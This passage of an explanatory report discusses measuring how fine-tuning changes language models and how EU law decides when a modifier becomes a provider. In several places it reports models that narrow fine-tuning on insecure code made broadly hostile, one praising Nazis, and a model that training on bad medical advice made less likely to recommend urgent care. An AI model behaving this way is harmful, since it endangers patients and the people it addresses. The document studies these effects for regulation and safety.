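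- A falls to 0.6 and B rises to 0.4: 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.09
- A falls to 0.4 and B rises to 0.6: 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.33

Only the larger shift changes the model's answer. If the two models gave identical probabilities, the KL divergence would be zero.

Usama and Qadir prove that an answer can change only if the KL divergence on that question is at least half the square of the gap between the original model's two highest answer probabilities. In the example the gap is 0.6, so the minimum is 0.18. If the original had been split 0.51 to 0.49, the minimum would be only 0.0002, so a tiny shift could be enough, which is why answers that were nearly tied change so often.

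Across the 256 variants, leakage and average KL divergence on out-of-scope questions had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the variants fall in the same order on both measures. The relationship also held within each model and each type of update.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because both figures come from the same option probabilities on the same questions, so KL divergence partly measures the same change it is used to predict. When KL divergence was measured on one set of questions and leakage on another, the correlation was still 0.92, but it fell to 0.59 among variants with leakage below 6%, the ones a developer might hope to certify. This test was fairer but still fairly easy, because both sets of questions came from the same pool.

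In a harder test of KL divergence, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025, *RL's Razor*) measured it only on the new task a model was learning and used it to predict how much the model would forget about other tasks. They compared it with other candidate measures in a small image network that first learned to recognise digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone. The table gives each measure's R², the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for.

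| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 0.96 |
| Total variation, a simpler distance between probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The network sometimes forgot nothing after a large change to its weights and a lot after a small one. This is evidence against using the size of the weight update as a proxy, which is one of the options in the proposal based on capability profiles.

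Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which training labels would teach the network the new task with the smallest possible KL divergence. A network trained on those labels forgot less than any other in the comparison. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers set the KL divergence themselves and then measured the forgetting.

The results for language models are weaker. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), another study of forgetting, found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. If the relationship is linear, KL divergence explains about 27% of the variation in lost performance. The study estimated KL divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation. But it also found that a larger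 divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

KL divergence is a promising measure, but its results have been mixed. Like a capability profile, it cannot be measured before training starts, and calculating it requires access to both models' probabilities.

### Leakage and compute

Neither Usama and Qadir nor Shenfeld and colleagues tested compute as a predictor, but their experiments allow some comparisons between compute and change. The medical update used 2,000 questions twice each, or 2 million tokens if the questions averaged 500 tokens. Even if Qwen's original training had used only a trillion tokens, the update would have taken about 1.3 millionths of the original compute, yet it changed nearly a tenth of the model's answers on other subjects.

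Usama and Qadir repeated this update, varying the number of passes through the data and the learning rate. The table shows the leakage in each case, as a percentage.

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.00003 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

Training for four passes instead of one quadruples the compute. This raised leakage by about a fifth at the lowest and highest learning rates and by about two thirds at the middle one. Raising the learning rate tenfold roughly doubled leakage without using more compute. For the news update, extra passes had no consistent effect.

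The content of the training data mattered far more. The medical and news updates used the same number of examples and training steps, but the news update leaked more than twice as much. Teaching Qwen the 400 false facts took half as many steps as the medical update but caused about ten times the leakage.

Reinforcement learning can use more compute and still change a model less. Usama and Qadir had Qwen2.5-7B write 19,200 answers to school mathematics problems and rewarded the correct ones. This almost certainly took more compute than the medical update, which trained on one-letter answers, but leakage was only 0.8%. The model could already solve most of the problems, so it had little to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less than one fine-tuned on given answers, even when both became equally good at the new task. They attribute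 this to reinforcement learning starting from answers the model already tends to give, which leads it to a solution close to the original model. A rule based on compute would usually rank reinforcement learning as the larger change, because the model also has to generate its attempts.

### Keeping an update in scope

The remedy that worked best was to train directly against leakage. Usama and Qadir call it anchoring. While the model learns the new task, the developer also gives it ordinary questions without answers and penalises any move away from the original model's probabilities:

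training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence on the ordinary questions

β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 10, leakage in Qwen fell from 9.9% to 1.4% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for the news update. Llama's results were similar, at 2.5% and 2.0%.

None of the ordinary LoRA updates was certified for a 5% limit. With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates were all certified on both models, after 200 to 1,750 questions. All six passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on questions set aside until the end. Anchoring also worked on the 72-billion-parameter model, but it did not make Mistral's updates reliably certifiable.

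Other methods either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Applying only a quarter of the news update, for example, reduced Qwen's leakage to 4.4%, but the share of science stories that the model refiled as the company wanted rose by only 36 points instead of 83. Anchoring kept the full effect, though it reduced Qwen's much smaller medical gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

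Anchoring also uses extra compute to reduce change. Full fine-tuning on one chip took less than three minutes without ordinary questions, and 21 to 23 minutes with many of them in each step, which is roughly nine times as long. With the added questions, leakage from the medical update to Qwen fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. A modifier who takes care to preserve the original model would therefore come closer to a compute threshold than one who doesn't.

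### What a certificate can miss

A low average can hide a large change in a small group of questions. After anchoring, the update that taught Qwen false facts leaked only 5.3% overall, but it still changed 89% of the answers to questions that resembled the edited facts but concerned other people or places. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for any group that matters. A hospital might want one for questions about children's doses.

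Leakage can also build up over several updates. The researchers applied four in a row, each with its own scope. Without anchoring, the final Qwen model differed from the original on 19.0% of questions outside all four scopes, and the final Llama model on 41.1%. Anchoring reduced these figures to 4.3% and 5.8%. A developer can get an overall limit by adding up the limits from successive certificates, but at 5% each the total reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits anything. Comparing the latest Qwen model directly with the original gave a much tighter limit, 5.2% instead of 12.0%. This supports the FDA's practice of comparing against the last cleared version.

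The measured change also depends on the format of the questions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed only 3.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's multiple-choice answers outside mathematics, so the update qualified for a 5% certificate. When the researchers asked short factual questions without answer options, 36.3% of the model's answers changed substantively. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced this only to 29.4%, and adding open questions to the anchoring reduced it to 12.3%.

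### Numerical noise

As the tests of Clef showed, processing questions in different batches can change some answers even when the weights stay the same. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101. Changing the batch size can change the order in which a model does its sums.

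Usama and Qadir therefore ran each original model twice with different batches and counted the answers that changed. Nobody can use a comparison of raw answers to certify that an update changed fewer answers than that.

| Type of output | Answers changed by re-batching alone (%) |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice letter | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Final answer to a mathematics problem | 4.0 to 6.8 |
| Short factual answer | 4.6 to 5.2 |
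| Open-ended chat | 11.4 to 21.4 |

These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For factual answers and chat, another language model judged whether the substance had changed, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements. The floor is higher for longer outputs because one different word early in an answer can change everything after it.

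In open-ended chat, ordinary updates changed the substance of 40% to 51% of answers. With anchoring, this fell to 23% to 25% for Qwen, close to the 21% caused by re-batching alone. No update could be certified to stay within even a 10% limit, and neither could the unchanged model, so a developer cannot show that an update left conversations outside its scope almost entirely alone. Large changes can still be detected, since 40% is well above the level caused by re-batching.

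This is a serious gap for general-purpose models, because people mostly use them for conversation. A skin-lesion program gives a narrow range of answers that a manufacturer can check against diagnoses. The chatbots that became hostile after training on insecure code were hostile mainly in open-ended answers, where the certificates do not work. Usama and Qadir suggest certifying only the change above the noise floor, or running models with software that gives the same result regardless of the batch.

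## A legal test that combines compute with risk

Usama and Qadir's certificates limit how many answers an update may change, but a harmless change counts as much as a dangerous one. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the European Commission's one-third threshold and adding a check for new or greater risks. The check comes from a method that engineers use to find faults in products and processes.

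### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg first consider two simpler rules. A regulator could presume that every fine-tuned model is new unless thorough testing shows that its risks have stayed the same. This rule would suit a law about risk, but many small companies could not do the testing. Or a regulator could presume that small modifications don't matter and use compute to decide which are small. This rule is predictable, but a little fine-tuning can make a model hostile, and compute can't measure a change to a prompt or a filter.

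Their own test works like this:

1. The modifier calculates its share of the original training compute. Above one third, it becomes a provider.
2. Whatever the share, the modifier also does a "consequence scan", which means working out whom the modified model could affect and what could go wrong for them.
3. If the scan finds a major risk resulting from the modification, the modifier becomes a provider even if it used almost no compute.
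4. The modifier can escape either result only with extensive evidence to the contrary.

The scan is part of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers rank possible failures by how severe they are, how often they are likely to occur and how hard they are to detect. They often score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A failure that scores 9, 3 and 8 gets 216, and one that scores 4, 6 and 2 gets 48, so the first needs attention sooner. Hacker and Holweg don't say whether a modifier should use such scores, or what score would make a risk "major".

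The relevant risks include discrimination, false or harmful statements, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. This list is much broader than the Commission's general test, which covers only generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Under the scan, a significant increase in any risk relevant to the AI Act triggers the ordinary provider duties, and an increase in systemic risk also triggers the testing duties. A modification can still be insubstantial if it worsens one risk but reduces others that matter more for the model's purpose.

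The scan also applies to changes that do not alter the weights. A chatbot that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but one that searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not. A system prompt that tells a model to produce hate speech could make its author a provider.

Two of the paper's examples show how much judgement this takes. In one, an AI maintenance assistant consults an outdated manual, and workers could be hurt or killed. Hacker and Holweg would not make its developer a model provider, because tests of the model would not reveal that the manual was out of date, and the developer can already be sued for negligence. In the other, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model falsely accuses someone of a crime. Hacker and Holweg would make that company a provider. The possible harm is worse in the maintenance case, so the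 outcome depends partly on whether a provider's duties would help prevent the harm.

They also presume that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is substantial unless the modifier shows otherwise. In support, they cite an estimate that post-training may have taken 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1, two thirds as much as everything before it. The presumption looks too broad as a measure of change. Usama and Qadir used a different kind of reinforcement learning, on mathematics, and it changed under 1% of a model's answers on other subjects.

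### A hospital supplier

Suppose a supplier fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to answer patients' messages to a hospital. It trains all the weights on 1.5 billion tokens of old messages and replies, using 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of the original compute. The supplier would need about 3,300 times as much text to reach the one-third threshold.

The Commission's criterion therefore gives no reason to call the supplier a provider. The general test probably doesn't either, because the model is about as capable and general as before, and a fault that affects one hospital's patients is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

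A consequence scan could well give the opposite result. The model might tell someone having a heart attack to wait and see, because the old replies may be mostly reassuring. People with the most alarming symptoms usually call an ambulance instead of writing a message. The hospital might be slow to notice the failure, since it may never hear from a patient who stays at home. Because the failure would be severe and hard to detect, the supplier would become a provider unless it had strong evidence that fine-tuning had not increased the risk.

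An experiment in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to get that evidence. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and another on good advice, with the same settings. They then gave the models 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms. The original model recommended immediate help in 29.0% of its answers. Training on bad advice lowered this by more than 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0), while training on good advice made no significant difference. A compute threshold would have treated the two copies alike. The researchers counted recommendations by searching for key phrases, so they may have missed some worded differently.

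The supplier could run the same comparison. If its version recommended urgent help as often as the original, the supplier would have a good argument that it is not a provider.

If the supplier did become a provider, patients would gain little, because the ordinary duties are mostly paperwork and none requires the supplier to test the model's medical advice. Hacker and Holweg recognise that the choice between all of a provider's duties and none is too crude. They propose new rules under which anyone who substantially modifies a model would have to evaluate its risks before release, in proportion to the change. After a minor modification, the scan and a written record would be enough. These rules would help the hospital's patients more than classifying the supplier as a provider would.

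### Who pays for the harm

If a patient dies after following the model's advice to wait, someone who substantially modified the model could be liable as its manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider by substantially modifying a model should automatically count as a manufacturer too, if the directive's other conditions are met. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in product-safety rules where these exist, and Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act the most specific safety law for AI.

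The argument for using one definition in both laws has gaps, although one definition would be simpler. The AI Act defines substantial modification only for high-risk systems, so applying it to models is an analogy. The Commission says its guidelines on providers do not extend to liability. If courts accepted the link but used compute alone to decide who is a provider, the hospital supplier would seem to be neither a provider nor a manufacturer. The link is therefore attractive only when combined with the consequence scan. Hacker and Holweg also say elsewhere in the paper that a modifier could be a manufacturer without being a provider, which conflicts with the one-to-one match they recommend.

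To divide liability, they would give the same inputs to the original and modified models:

- If the original does not produce the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier is liable.
- If the original does produce it at such a rate, its developer is liable.
- If the modification made an existing problem worse, both may be liable.

Ciaperoni and colleagues' results would fit the last category. Their original model already failed to recommend urgent help in most cases, and the bad training made it fail more often. We can't tell from these rates whether the original model would have given a particular patient the right answer.

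The comparison is possible only if somebody has kept the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository for original models. If a developer had not deposited its model, a new law could presume that the fault was already in the original unless the developer proved otherwise.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property and data. Discrimination and defamation fall under national law, where the person harmed usually must prove fault. These laws can still apply to companies whose software produces harmful text automatically. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them.

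### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act already has a test for changes to high-risk AI systems, and it does not use compute. The hospital supplier may have to apply it to the finished product, because AI systems that serve as medical devices can be high-risk. These systems need a conformity assessment before they go on sale. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it does either of two things:

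- it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight
- it changes the system's intended purpose

The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If an outsider made the change, they become its provider. CERRE, the think tank whose June 2026 paper examines this test, says EU lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

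In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It later also uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as using the software for every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score could change who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same.

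The test also works badly when several systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's surgical risk, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it within a plan approved in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it and neither system has been substantially modified.

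The test does not carry over to general-purpose models because they lack the baseline it needs, which for a high-risk system is an assessed purpose and a list of requirements that the system met on a certain date. If a developer released a model to answer questions on any subject, fine-tuning it to answer patients does not clearly change its purpose. The requirements for high-risk systems also do not apply to the model, so a modification cannot make it stop complying with them. CERRE makes this point about general-purpose systems such as chatbots, but it applies at least as strongly to the models inside them. Hacker and Holweg's approach supplies part of the baseline, since a modifier can compare its model with the original, but it sets no standard for how much worse the modified model may be.

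The Act has a rule for general-purpose systems that someone uses for a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a chatbot, using only a prompt template, becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not trained the model. CERRE is less sure what happens if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and some of them start using it to compare job candidates.

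The EU AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, although draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk had appeared. CERRE recommends that the new guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. It also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series of papers. Such companies would benefit from a narrow definition, but CERRE says the views are the author's own.

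### Other ways to choose who has duties

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, instead ask how a regulator could single out the few modifiers who need regulating. Ideally, a criterion would be closely related to risk, easy to measure and hard to game, and would not cover too many people. The table gives their view of six possible criteria.

| Criterion | Advantages | Faults |
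|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Easy to measure; tends to pick out developers with the most resources | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; developers can stop just below the threshold |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure; says more than the type of modification alone | Misses small harmful datasets and changes made without fine-tuning |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Can target dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons | Hard to separate weapons data from ordinary biology |
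| Type of modification | Easy to measure; altering safety features is a fairly good sign of some risks | Ignores how large the change is; new techniques can make it outdated |
| Size of the firm | Easy to measure; targets those with the most resources | A poor guide to risk |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Requires testing, and only after the modification |

Williams and colleagues suggest using the amount of data instead when developers can't measure compute accurately. This changes little for full fine-tuning, because the data share and the compute share are the same.

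Since no single criterion is good enough, they sketch a combined test, which applies only if the original model is already regulated. A modifier has duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or has some other reason to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks in dangerous fields, or the use of a lot of compute. The compute threshold for modifications could start at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. If original models were regulated from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifications would be 10^24 FLOP. The modifier would have to register with a regulator and show that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken measures to control it.

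The hospital supplier would probably have no duties under this test, because it used little compute, did not knowingly weaken any safeguards, and has no reason to suspect a fault it has not looked for. Hacker and Holweg's scan would at least make the supplier check for faults. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that general criteria leave modifiers to judge their own work. They would also start with voluntary guidance and duties for original developers, and regulate modifiers directly only if harm continued.

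They take one of their precedents from aviation. A company that wants to add winglets to an approved aircraft to save fuel needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, not just whether the winglets themselves are sound. Minor changes face less scrutiny, while a very extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. The level of scrutiny depends on what a change does to the aircraft. Regulators can judge this because they have an approved design to compare the changed aircraft with, but a general-purpose model has no such design.

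### Identity by function

These rules all rest on a view of when a changed thing is still the same thing. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that an AI system's identity depends on what it is for, the standards it has to meet to be trustworthy, and how well it meets them overall. On this account, a system remains the same as long as all three do, even if its code and weights change completely.

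Ferrario applies this to software that sorts emergency patients as high or low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month. The provider also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and a feature that explains what would have given a patient a higher priority. The software's accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians believe it has become a substantially different system, and some no longer trust it. Unless the provider had planned these changes from the start, it is probably a new system by Ferrario's criteria, because the standards for fairness and explanation have changed.

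This account closely matches the AI Act's test for high-risk systems. It also covers when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system, which the Act leaves open for many high-risk systems. If the hospital supplier sold slightly different versions to twelve hospitals and one version gave dangerous advice, a regulator would need to know whether the other eleven had to be withdrawn too.

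The weak point is the single overall score for trustworthiness. If a provider averages accuracy and fairness, and accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while fairness rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the average stays at 0.8 and the system would count as unchanged. Ferrario also notes that treating function as intended purpose requires some care with systems built on language models. It is hard to say what a general-purpose model's function is.

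### Explaining what changed

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that after an update that changes a model's behaviour, developers write a "transition report" describing what changed, what caused it and how to reverse it. Their medical experiment shows what such a report might contain. They compared the original model with the badly trained one layer by layer and found the largest difference near the end of the network. When they replaced the badly trained model's activity in one late layer with the original's, its rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points. The same replacement had no significant effect on the model trained on good advice.

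They also searched the training data for examples that pushed the model towards its bad answers. One of the closest described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort as possible signs of a heart attack, then attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain. The hospital supplier could remove such examples and retrain the model, and finding them would be strong evidence about who was responsible for the harm.

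A transition report cannot replace a threshold. Ciaperoni and colleagues chose 10 percentage points as the smallest change worth explaining, and say that the right figure depends on the use. The full analysis needs access to the internals of both models and takes more resources as models grow. It also explains only changes that someone has already found.

### Legal certainty and small firms

The main objection to the combined test is that it loses much of the advantage of using compute alone. The hospital supplier can calculate its compute share in a few minutes, before it starts, and get the same answer as a regulator would. But two careful people could do a consequence scan and disagree about whether a risk is major. Thousands of small companies would also have to do one, often without a lawyer or a safety specialist.

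Hacker and Holweg answer that the scan is only a moderate burden, because small firms could do a simpler version, using templates for the documentation and following established codes of conduct. They also point out that small firms are as liable as large ones if their products hurt people. Their answer is convincing about the burden, at least for the hospital supplier, which would be reckless to release its model without considering what harm bad advice could do. For a company that fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions, the scan should take very little time.

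Their answer on certainty is weaker. They call the compute threshold a bright line, but in their test it gives certainty only to companies above it. A company above one third knows that it is a provider, unless it can prove otherwise. Nearly every modifier is below the threshold and can't know whether it is a provider until it has done the scan. The Commission's indicative criterion has a similar problem in principle, but a company that relies on it can at least cite the Commission's own figure. Published examples like those CERRE recommends would help, and so would a rule protecting companies that did a reasonable scan and kept a record of it.

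A scan may also miss the kind of change that Hacker and Holweg use to justify scanning. They cite experiments in which narrow fine-tuning made models broadly hostile. Someone scanning a dataset of insecure code would worry about hacked programs, but would hardly predict that the model would praise Nazis. Usama and Qadir likewise found that a description of an update is a poor guide to its side effects. Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models, but their lighter rules for minor modifications would not require any tests before release.
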